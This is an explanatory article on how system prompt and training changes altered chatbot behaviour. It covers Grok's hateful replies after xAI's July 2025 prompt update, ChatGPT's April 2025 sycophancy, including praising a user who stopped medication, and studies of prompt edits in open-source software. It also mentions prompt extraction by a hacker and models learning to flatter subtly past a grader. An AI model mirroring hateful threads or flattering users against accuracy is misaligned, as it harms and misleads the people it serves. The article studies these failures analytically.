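xAI published its own explanation late on 11 July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated some code that runs before the bot's model receives its input. The update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired but not deleted. xAI staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., 16 hours after the update. The company wrote that the language model itself was not the cause and that no other service using a Grok model was affected.

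The added text contained 11 instructions. xAI used ablation to find the harmful ones, and it blamed three:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise being engaging over its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already showed, including hate speech. The second line is ordinary style advice and would be harmless under a post about cooking, but following it under a hateful post means writing a hateful reply. That reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next answer has more of the same tone to match.

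xAI deleted the added instructions and reorganised the code. It also tested the bot on simulated versions of the threads that had gone wrong, and promised to publish the new prompt.

xAI released no figures from its ablations, so outsiders cannot tell how much each line contributed. Its explanation also does not rule out the two lines that were already public as a cause. On 10 July, before the explanation appeared, Simon Willison had guessed from the published prompt that those two lines were the root of the problem. They may have been harmful only in combination with the retired text, but xAI has not reported testing this.

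Some critics doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation. In a comment quoted by Willison, the programmer Ian Bicking argued that a small change to the system prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism. If it could do this to Grok, Bicking wrote, then xAI was taking a looser approach to safety than its competitors. This objection is compatible with xAI's account, because the added lines may have triggered the behaviour in a model whose training gave it too little resistance.

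### The May safeguards, tested in July

After the May episode, xAI announced three remedies, quoted by IT-Online. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing website GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, because somebody had circumvented the existing review in May. It would also set up a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. Weaknesses in all three became apparent less than two months later.

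The prompts that xAI published did not include the text it blamed, so the public could not have seen it and objected. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched their history and found no trace of the line about offending people who are politically correct. He noted that xAI was updating the repository by hand and urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went into use.

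xAI made review compulsory after somebody changed the prompt without permission in May. The July failure was different. xAI did not describe that update as unauthorised, and it may well have gone through review. But the engineers who approved it would have looked at the altered code, which need not have included any of the old instructions. A line of code that switches on an existing file can look trivial, whatever the file contains. To catch this, a reviewer needs to see the complete text that the model will receive before and after the change.

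It is also hard to judge how firmly xAI enforced its review rule. A code repository that rejects unapproved changes does not help if an employee can edit the prompt directly on the running system. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI had not explained how an unauthorised person gained such extensive access in May, or why nobody noticed at first. Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether the additional checks prevented such direct edits.

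Monitoring detected the July problem, but slowly. The faulty instructions went live at 11 p.m., when a round-the-clock team should have been on duty, but xAI says it first noticed the problem the next morning. Even if staff noticed only at noon, the bot stayed online for another three hours. xAI has not said when the first offensive reply appeared or whether the new team was fully in place by then, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from detecting the problem and how much from deciding what to do about it. After July, the company announced more monitoring tools and pre-release checks but did not describe them in detail.

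### What outsiders can check in a public prompt

The repository has still proved useful, because its dated versions let people compare an announcement with the actual edit. In mid-July 2025, for example, xAI disclosed two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When asked for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said, and when asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes. xAI said it had adjusted the prompts, and Willison could point to the new lines. One required Grok's answers to come from its own "independent analysis", and another told it not to trust outside sources about its identity.

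Old versions of the prompt also make experiments possible. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

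This is much better evidence than a collection of screenshots, because the reporters could ask the same questions while changing the prompt. It also shows that the political effect did not depend on unauthorised edits. xAI openly published the instruction about politically incorrect claims, withdrew it in response to the July episode, and restored it on 15 July. However, the API does not reproduce the threads on X or any text that xAI's code adds, so the newspaper's results apply to the published prompts and not necessarily to every reply that users saw.

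Researchers can also use a known prompt as a baseline. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of methods for detecting ideological bias, compared Grok 4 under its original system prompt with Grok 4 under a version that the researchers rewrote to reflect a conservative Christian worldview.

Publishing a prompt does not prove that the bot uses it. An outsider can ask the live bot to print its prompt and compare the two, but the model may refuse, paraphrase or make something up. Publication also makes this check less reliable. When a user apparently extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, Willison noted that the model might have found the regular Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. Outsiders can also compare the live bot's answers with those of the same model under the published prompt. A large difference would suggest that something is missing from the published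 prompt, but it would not show what.

A repository of prompts also cannot show changes to the model. In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, even when the question was rephrased. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about those methods as well.

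Finally, a company chooses which prompts to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists what xAI's repository covered in November 2025: Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and short texts that xAI adds before requests made through its API. The list does not include the prompts for Grok's personas, which are characters that users can talk to. 404 Media had found those prompts exposed on Grok's website, including an instruction to act as a "crazy conspiracist".

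### What xAI publishes now

In late 2025 xAI was still more open about its prompts than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not publish the system prompts of their leading models. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps and kept a log of changes, but left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

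xAI's openness about the bot on X has since lapsed, or at least appears to have. The company went by the name SpaceXAI in the summer of 2026 and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. In September 2026 SpaceXAI's GitHub page still offered the prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot on X, but the last update to them dated from 18 November 2025. The company has released several models since then, including Grok 4.6 in August 2026, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered. It is possible that the newer models run on the old prompts, but it is more likely that the company has changed the prompts without publishing them.

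SpaceXAI's most recent disclosure concerns a different product, the programming assistant Grok Build. In July 2026, after users discovered that Grok Build could upload their entire project folders to the company's servers, SpaceXAI released the program's code, including its system prompts. Willison found that the company had published everything as a single version with no earlier history, so readers could see the instructions at that point but not how they had changed.

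## GPT-4o, April 2025: instructions and training changed together

xAI maintained that the language model was not the cause of Grok's July posts. When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, the model had certainly changed, and the system prompt may have contributed too. OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please people at the expense of accuracy.

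Some of the examples were comic and others alarming. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

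By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

### Training changes that each looked beneficial

OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. For each update to GPT-4o, engineers test many small adjustments to the training separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. The training has two main stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the model's behaviour depends on how much weight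 each signal gets.

The April update changed memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user), the use of feedback and the freshness of the training data, among other things. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores an honest answer three points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer two points higher. If engineers add only one new signal, the honest answer still leads by one point. If they add both, the flattering answer leads by one point, and training pushes the model towards flattery. Engineers who tested each new signal separately would miss the problem.

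OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It has not published measurements of the changes separately and in combination. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a *New York Times* article for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The two accounts are compatible, since that weight might have done less harm without the other changes.

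Anthropic's overlapping changes to Claude Code in 2026 had different start and end dates, but OpenAI released all its training changes in one model, so nobody outside the company could remove one to see its effect.

### How strong the evidence about the prompt is

Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, gave the first sign that the prompt mattered. In a post on X announcing a first fix for the sycophancy, quoted in Willison's *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, he wrote that OpenAI had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". McLaughlin had access to the system, and his statement directly links the launch prompt to the problem. But it is a single sentence, written before OpenAI had finished investigating, and he did not say how large the effects were. OpenAI's later account mentions the system prompt only as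 a remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that this leaves open whether the update included a change to the prompt.

The leaked prompts are weaker evidence. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its instructions before and after the fix, and Willison compared the two texts. The earlier one included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe", while the later one included instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI published neither text, so both are as hard to verify as the supposed Grok prompt from May.

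On 30 April Willison wrote that he had decided to believe that removing the "vibe" line was part of the fix, because OpenAI had not denied it. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the phrase was not the cause, and that other observers reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. If it had been there that long, the line cannot by itself explain why the flattery got worse in late April. It could still have done more harm with the new model than with the old one, because a model trained to seek approval may go further in following an instruction to match the user's mood.

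The best-documented evidence is the emergency edit to the prompt, which OpenAI confirms it made on Sunday night "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". The edit shows that the company expected the prompt to affect sycophancy. It does not show that the earlier prompt had caused the sycophancy, because an instruction against flattery can suppress a habit that came entirely from training. OpenAI has not published measurements of how well the edit worked.

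According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said after the rollback that she considered system prompts too blunt to reliably produce subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published later in 2025, states that prompts are easy to change but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than further training.

But later experiments found large effects. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressured eight models over five exchanges, in 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 64.4% of the scenarios with a basic system prompt and in 7.4% with one that told it to put accuracy first. The accuracy prompt reduced every model's failure rate by at least 24 percentage points, more than the 3 to 5 points that could be noise.

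The same accuracy prompt made models colder. In separate scenarios about acknowledging what users had shared, Gemini's failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. This supports Jang's remark about bluntness, but a more careful prompt that combined firmness with warmth avoided most of the problem. It reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9% without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The study also used models from 2026, which may follow instructions more closely than GPT-4o did.

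### Why outsiders cannot separate the causes

ChatGPT's users never got to choose a combination of model and prompt. They received whichever one was running at the time:

| Period in 2025 | Model | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier version | Unpublished |
| 24 to 27 April | April update, reaching all users by the 25th | Launch prompt, possibly different from the earlier one |
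| Night of 27 April | April update | Emergency edit |
| From 28 April | Earlier version, gradually restored | Adjusted prompt |

Both the model and the prompt changed between 26 April and 30 April, so comparing ChatGPT's answers on those dates can't separate the effects of the two changes. The new model ran with different instructions only in the hours between the Sunday edit and the rollback, and few people were running careful tests that night.

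According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, also considered too sycophantic. The restored model was therefore not a neutral baseline either, but OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### A two-by-two test

OpenAI could separate the effects by running the old and new models with both the old and new prompts on the same conversations. The scores below are invented and show the percentage of replies that graders judge sycophantic.

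| | Old prompt | Launch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 10% | 14% |
| **April model** | 22% | 41% |

In this example, the launch prompt adds 4 points with the old model but 19 with the April model. The difference, 15 points, is the interaction: the extra sycophancy that appears only when the new model and the new prompt run together. The total rise of 31 points therefore has three parts:

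41 − 10 = 4 (prompt alone) + 12 (model alone) + 15 (interaction)

Restoring only the old prompt would lower the rate from 41% to 22%, removing 19 of the 31 points. Restoring only the old model would lower it to 14%, removing 27. Someone who saw only the first change would attribute 61% of the rise to the prompt, while someone who saw only the second would attribute 87% to the model. These shares add up to more than 100% because either change removes the 15-point interaction. How to divide those 15 points between the prompt and the model is a matter of convention, since they appear only when both are new.

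The emergency prompt needs its own column. Suppose it brought the April model's rate down to 12%. That would be a 29-point improvement, but the launch prompt had added only 19 points to that model's rate. The other 10 points would come from the new instruction against flattery. A successful prompt edit is therefore weak evidence of how much the previous prompt contributed to the problem. If OpenAI had not changed its prompt at launch, a better comparison would be the same prompt with and without the "vibe" line, on both models.

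Such a test needs many conversations. With 100 independent conversations in each cell, the 95% margin of error on the interaction in this example would be about 15.5 points either way, so the result could be due to chance. With 500, it would be about 7 points.

The size of an interaction also depends on how researchers measure change. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the accuracy prompt lowered Gemini's failure rate by 57.0 percentage points and GPT-6-Astra's by 24.3, from 27.4% to 3.1%. The prompt seems to have worked much better on Gemini when the change is measured in points, but it removed about 89% of each model's failures.

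Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran a two-by-two test of a related question, comparing GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API. Each combination had 14 conversations of 20 turns with simulated users who had conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions, through the API as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, though the difference was smaller, so testing only one model would have given a misleading answer about the other.

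That experiment shows why outsiders cannot recreate ChatGPT just by using the API, even though OpenAI offered the API versions tested as equivalents of the models on its website. It does not isolate the system prompt's effect, because the website may also add moderation filters and other software.

### Why the update passed its tests

Before releasing the combined model, OpenAI tested it on mathematics, coding, general usefulness, personality and safety, and the results generally looked good. But the safety tests that could stop a release were mainly about harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

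OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. According to four employees, people preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. But the test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to earn. If people tend to reward flattery, that tendency will distort the training and the test in the same direction. A vote on a single reply also doesn't measure how someone feels after a week of constant praise. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

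Before the release, some expert testers who had talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though OpenAI says they were concerned more about tone and style than sycophancy. The warning seems clearer in the *Times* account, in which members of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the candidate was too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the test users had liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

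### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Mowshowitz wanted a stronger rule under which expert testers could veto a release until someone persuaded them otherwise. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for independent checks of them.

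The following month OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the grader behind that score misses subtle flattery, the model can learn to flatter subtly, and a test that uses the same grader won't detect it. Pulipaka and colleagues ask developers not to train on their own benchmark for this reason. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, similarly warned in Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025) that a model told not to be sycophantic may learn to avoid only the obvious cases.

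OpenAI's promised release checks apply to model updates. The company also said it would refine its system prompts to discourage sycophancy, but it did not say whether a prompt edit like the one on 27 April would have to pass the same checks.

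## Prompt edits in 243 open-source projects

Companies usually describe a prompt edit only after it has gone wrong, as Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI did. Ordinary edits are easier to study in open-source software, where anyone can read successive versions of a file. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida et al., 2024), the first large study of this kind, examined 1,262 changed prompts from 243 GitHub projects. It looked at what developers had altered, whether they had recorded it, whether the new text contradicted the rest of the prompt, and whether the model's output changed as intended.

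Most of these prompts are templates for a single task, such as writing a database query, with gaps that the program fills in as it runs. Few resemble the long system prompt of a product like ChatGPT, but developers editing either kind have to ask what else a new sentence will affect.

### How the researchers collected and labelled the changes

Tafreshipour and colleagues started from PromptSet, a collection of 61,448 prompts that an earlier team had extracted from 20,598 Python projects. Many entries were fragments of a few words, because developers often keep the parts of a prompt in separate variables and join them only when the program runs. The researchers removed empty and non-English entries and anything shorter than 15 words, which also excluded complete but trivial prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." They then kept only projects with at least 50 stars (GitHub's version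 of a bookmark), ten contributors and six months of activity, which left 1,568 projects.

For each project, the researchers compared every saved version of each file that contained a prompt, up to 1 August 2024, with the version before it. They found changes in only 243 projects. The study's percentages describe edited prompts, so they cannot show how often developers leave a prompt unchanged.

Two of the researchers compared the old and new texts. They worked out a set of categories on a sample of 225 changes and then labelled another 65 independently to see whether they agreed. Because a change could have several labels, they divided the number of labels that both people had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen:

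J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one researcher labels a change as an addition and a rephrasing, and the other labels it only as an addition, J is 50%. J averaged 65% over the 65 changes. The two researchers then each labelled a share of the remaining changes, so differences of a few percentage points between categories may reflect who did the labelling.

### Why prompts tend to grow

The 1,262 changed prompts contained 1,463 edits.

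| Type of edit | What the developer did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Put in a new instruction, example or other part | 440 | 30.1% |
| Modification | Changed the meaning of an existing part | 373 | 25.5% |
| Rephrasing | Changed the wording but kept the meaning | 254 | 17.4% |
| Removal | Deleted a part | 129 | 8.8% |
| Formatting | Changed the layout or spacing | 116 | 7.9% |
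| Correction | Fixed spelling or grammar | 71 | 4.9% |
| Generalisation | Replaced fixed text with a variable | 34 | 2.3% |
| Restructuring | Moved existing parts around | 29 | 2.0% |
| Uncategorised | Made an unusual or ambiguous change | 17 | 1.1% |

Developers added something 3.4 times as often as they removed something. Additions outnumbered removals by 311, or roughly one extra part for every four changed prompts. The table counts edits, not words, so it does not measure growth directly, but the prompts must have become longer unless the modifications and rephrasings shortened them a great deal.

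The prompts mostly gained rules. About 60% of the additions, modifications and removals concerned "considerations", the study's term for instructions and constraints on how the model should do its task. Additions of considerations outnumbered removals by almost four to one. Developers deleted background information as often as they added it, and they changed the statement of the task itself only twice.

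Adding a rule is easy to justify because it is usually meant to fix a bad answer or support a new feature. To delete one, a developer has to find out whether anything still depends on it, which is mostly guesswork without tests. This explanation fits the finding that 59.7% of the commits that changed a prompt were adding a feature to the software, while 18.9% were fixing a bug. (A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together in the project's history.) These figures are rough because a language model sorted the commits, using an approach that had been right only 51% of the time in earlier work.

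Later research suggests that developers also replace a lot of text. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), two of them from the same team, ran 1,886 releases of five coding assistants, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They recorded the first request that each release sent to its model. Between the earliest and latest releases, the request grew in four assistants, by a factor of 1.4 in Gemini CLI and 7.8 in Codex. In the fifth, OpenCode, it shrank by almost a quarter.

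Developers added 3,108 segments of about a sentence each to the instructions, not counting formal tool definitions, and removed 2,751. They added 306,176 characters and removed 263,685, a net gain of only 42,491. Claude Code's rule about code comments, for example, changed five times.

That is about 1.1 additions for each removal, compared with 3.4 in the earlier study, but the two ratios are not directly comparable. When a developer rewrote most of a sentence, Paixão and colleagues counted a removal and an addition, whereas Tafreshipour and colleagues could have labelled the same edit as one modification. The newer study measured characters, so it is better evidence about the amount of text, but it covers only five heavily used products, which makes it weaker evidence about ordinary applications.

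The edits to coding assistants also came in bursts. Only 29% of releases changed an instruction or a tool definition, and in each assistant, five to ten releases accounted for half of all the characters edited.

Anthropic's published prompts for its chat assistant show a similar amount of replacement. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) compared 12 dated versions of the prompt for the Sonnet models. Each revision added or removed a total of 1,319 words on average, for a net change of 362, so tracking only the prompt's length would have missed most of the editing. They found more than ten times as much change between versions in a series of leaked Claude prompts, but they advise against treating such a series as a history of the product. Two leaked texts may differ only because one of them is incomplete.

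### What developers recorded about their edits

Developers write a short message describing each commit they save. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to find the messages that mentioned a prompt change, and it identified 204 of 931 (21.9%). The researchers read these and judged that 142 gave only a general description, such as "Tweak prompts", while the other 62 were more specific, such as "Fix context position in Llama2 QA prompt". So only about one commit in 15 had a message that gave any detail about the prompt change.

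A team trying to find out when its assistant started giving worse answers might search the project's commit history for the word "prompt". In these projects, that search would have missed more than three-quarters of the relevant commits. The team could still find the edits by comparing versions of the right file, but it would have to guess why someone made them.

The 21.9% figure probably understates how often developers explain their prompt edits. A commit message like "Support CSV files" may fully explain a new sentence about CSV files without mentioning the prompt. The 2024 study also looked only at commit messages, and developers often give their reasons in pull requests, where they propose changes and colleagues discuss them.

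Paixão and colleagues looked for the reasons behind 496 prompt changes in the four assistants whose code is public, including in pull requests, review comments and linked bug reports. They found a stated reason for 90% of the changes, but only 48% came with a reason for altering the instructions. In the other 42%, the developers had explained only the accompanying code, such as a new feature. Of the changes made without a pull request, 38% had no stated reason, compared with 7% of those that went through one.

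Developers gave a direct explanation for 236 changes to instructions, and for 146 of these they said they wanted to correct something the model did. A note about the original fault can later help someone decide whether a new model still needs the instruction.

### How an edit makes a prompt contradict itself

Tafreshipour and colleagues looked for contradictions by having a language model compare the old and new versions of each prompt and decide whether the change conflicted with the rest of the text. The model flagged 205 of the 1,262 changes. Two of the researchers reviewed these and confirmed 15, so more than nine in ten of the flags were false alarms.

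One confirmed case comes from gpt_automate, a project in which a model writes software in instalments. The prompt began with an instruction to generate code "in chunks of 400 lines at a time" and ended with "Generate the next 400 lines:". A developer changed the first number to 150 but left the second alone, so the two instructions conflicted.

Each sentence makes sense by itself, and the program would run as before, since ordinary software doesn't check whether two sentences in a prompt agree. The model has to follow one or the other, and it might not follow the same one on every request. A file of 1,200 lines takes eight requests if the model follows the opening and three if it follows the ending. The study does not give the developer's reason for the edit. But if long answers had been getting cut off, some probably still would have been, because the old number was in the last line the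 model read before writing.

A reviewer could easily have missed this, because GitHub usually shows only the altered lines and a few lines around them, and the second number could have been too far down to appear. The developer could have avoided the problem by storing the number once, as a variable, and having the program insert it in both places. Only 2.3% of the edits in the study made a prompt more general in this way.

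Searching the prompt for "400" would also have revealed the conflict. Other contradictions are harder to find because they depend on what the instructions mean. In another project, a prompt for writing a book required chapters to be "a meaningful length and not short", and a developer later added "Keep it short!"

Eight of the 15 confirmed cases were conflicts between considerations like these. Four were errors in structure, such as a misplaced tag marking the end of the instructions. In the remaining three, the wording no longer matched a required format. One of these prompts originally asked the model to buy some movies. A developer changed "buy" to "watch" but kept the label for a purchase, so the program might still have bought them.

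Fifteen cases in 1,262 changes is about 1.2%, which is low for a single edit. But a contradiction stays in the prompt until somebody notices it. If every edit had a 1.2% chance of introducing one, independently of the others, and nobody fixed any, a prompt would have an 11% chance of containing at least one after ten edits and a 45% chance after 50 (1 − 0.988⁵⁰ ≈ 0.45). The risk per edit may also rise as a prompt gets longer, because ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict and twenty form 190.

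The true rate could be well above 1.2%. The researchers do not report checking any of the 1,057 changes that the model labelled consistent. If 2% of those contained a contradiction, there would be 21 more cases, which is more than the study found. The method also could not detect a conflict between two parts of a prompt that PromptSet stored as separate entries. It counted only conflicts that an edit introduced, so it left out contradictions that were in a prompt from the start.

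Looser methods produce much higher numbers. Patsakis and colleagues searched 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, for certain kinds of wording and found that 286 contained requests for both brevity and thoroughness. They point out that this does not prove the prompts are contradictory. A developer can reasonably request short replies in conversation and a thorough answer when the user wants a report.

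### Whether the edits worked

Tafreshipour and colleagues also tried to find out whether prompt edits had the effects developers wanted. They selected 101 projects whose commit messages documented a prompt change and tried to run the old and new versions, but succeeded in only seven. Many of the others had no tests for the part of the program that used the model. Prompts also often depended on user input, a database or an outside service, so the researchers could not reconstruct the full text the model would have received.

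In four of the seven projects, the output changed as the developer had intended. One of these edits was meant to make the prompt more straightforward and focused on the main task, and the answers became more straightforward and focused too. In two projects the output stayed the same, even though one developer had changed the prompt substantially by adding examples. In the last project the output changed, but the model added material that the developer had not asked for in the edit.

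Seven cases are too few to estimate how often edits succeed, since four successes out of seven are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The researchers do not mention running each version several times, so random variation could explain some of the results, including the unexpected material. The more useful finding is that 94 of the 101 projects could not provide what an outsider needed to check an edit.

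A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in the tests for 439 applications built around AI agents and 39 software frameworks used to build them. Prompts appeared in around 1% of the tests, while more than 70% dealt with tools and workflows, which behave predictably. The study covered only automated tests stored with the code. Some developers may test new prompts by hand or keep their evaluations elsewhere, but the next person to edit the prompt can't easily repeat those checks.

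Prompts also seem to get little attention when the model changes. Providers regularly retire old models, and every application that uses one must then switch to another. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected 5,139 commits that appeared to make such a switch. Only 8% showed signs of a change to the prompt, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Yet 78% of the applications used the model through prompts alone, with no sign of tools, document retrieval or custom training, so the prompt was the main thing their developers could adjust. In most cases they only replaced the old model's name with the new one.

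Kim's percentages are approximate. Two people checked a sample of the commits and judged only 62% to be genuine switches away from a retired model. Kim identified prompt changes by searching commit messages for keywords, so if developers mention such changes as rarely as they did in the 2024 study, many more than 8% may have edited their prompts.

Some companies do more. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the developers of Tursio, a search application for businesses, moved it to newer models. OpenAI had warned that prompts written for other models "may not immediately work" with GPT-4.1, and Anthropic later gave a similar warning for Opus 4.7. The Tursio team added new prompts and built a test environment for future moves.

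Developers sometimes leave a note in the code when they know that a prompt needs work. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, searched for comments in which programmers admitted to unfinished or makeshift work, and classified a sample of 998. Prompts were the subject of 66, more than any other issue specific to language models. One comment was "TODO: refine the prompt template". The study used PromptSet, as the 2024 study did, so it does not independently confirm the earlier findings. It also counts only problems that developers had noticed. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that most neglect of prompts goes unnoticed because a regression gives no signal if nobody has defined what the prompt should achieve or tested it. The article does not measure this, but the scarcity of prompt tests makes it plausible.

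### Projects and prompts outside the sample

The 2024 study covers public Python projects, and companies with private code may record and test their prompts more carefully, or less. The researchers selected established projects, with at least 50 stars and ten contributors, so smaller ones may well have poorer records. The histories end in August 2024, and developers have since moved to newer models. Nobody has yet published a comparable history of edits across hundreds of ordinary applications for 2025 or 2026.

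*Prompts in the Wild* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2026), a newer collection, classifies the languages, tasks and instructions of 57,640 prompts from application code on GitHub. It records only each prompt's current text and the date of its last change, so the data cannot show how the prompts developed.

In *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, Li, Masri and colleagues (2025) examined 24,800 prompts in 92 projects of a different kind, which store prompts without any program code. Among the prompts meant for use in a specific application, the median length was 475 words, and an automatic checker found at least one spelling error in 96.7%. Longer texts contain more errors, and the checker may have flagged technical terms, but the result still suggests that few people proofread these prompts. This fits the small share of corrections among the edits in the 2024 study.

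Li and colleagues also found that 10.1% of the prompts were exact duplicates. Twelve of the 92 projects contained several copies of the same prompt, and 15 contained a prompt that also appeared in another project. These figures include only exact matches, so the number of prompts that began as copies and were later edited is unknown.

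## Prompts shared or written by several teams

Edited copies of a prompt matter most inside a company, because two copies can lead a model to give the same customer different answers. Teams can also interfere with each other's work by editing a shared prompt or by writing separate instructions that software combines into one input.

### Three routes from separate edits to inconsistent answers

Suppose a retailer's web team runs a chat assistant whose system prompt includes the line "Customers can return any item within 30 days." The company then adds an assistant to its phone app and another to answer e-mail. A separate team runs each one and starts from a copy of the web prompt.

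In March the company cuts the return period for electronics to 14 days. The web and app teams update their copies of the prompt, but nobody tells the e-mail team. A customer with a 20-day-old laptop is now refused a refund on the website but offered one by e-mail. A reviewer who reads only the outdated prompt will see nothing wrong, because it doesn't contradict itself. Comparing the copies would reveal the error, but each also contains deliberate local changes, which slow the comparison.

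To prevent a repeat, the company moves its returns policy into one file that all three assistants load. Any correction or mistake in the file now affects every product at once. After a series of frauds, the web team adds this line to the file: "Ask for the order number before discussing a refund." This works on the website, where customers can look up their orders. But many people who write to the e-mail assistant received the item as a gift and have no order number, and the assistant now keeps asking them for one. The e-mail team may well suspect the model first, because the team itself has changed nothing.

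The shared file is also only one layer of the model's instructions. Suppose the legal team writes a company-wide rule never to promise a date for a refund. The app team's prompt asks the assistant to tell customers when to expect their money, and the payments team ends the description of its refund-lookup tool with "Always give the user the estimated date." Each team has a good reason for its instruction, but none of them sees the combined prompt. The model receives all three and may give a date in one conversation and withhold it in the next. Anthropic found similar conflicts between the layers of Claude Code's input.

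Sharing a prompt also increases the number of places where an edit can do harm. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 30 products load the same file, and that an edit has a 5% chance of harming each product, independently of the others. The chance that it harms at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

or about 79%. An editor who tests only one of the 30 products will usually miss this. In about 74% of cases, that product would be unharmed while at least one other suffered.

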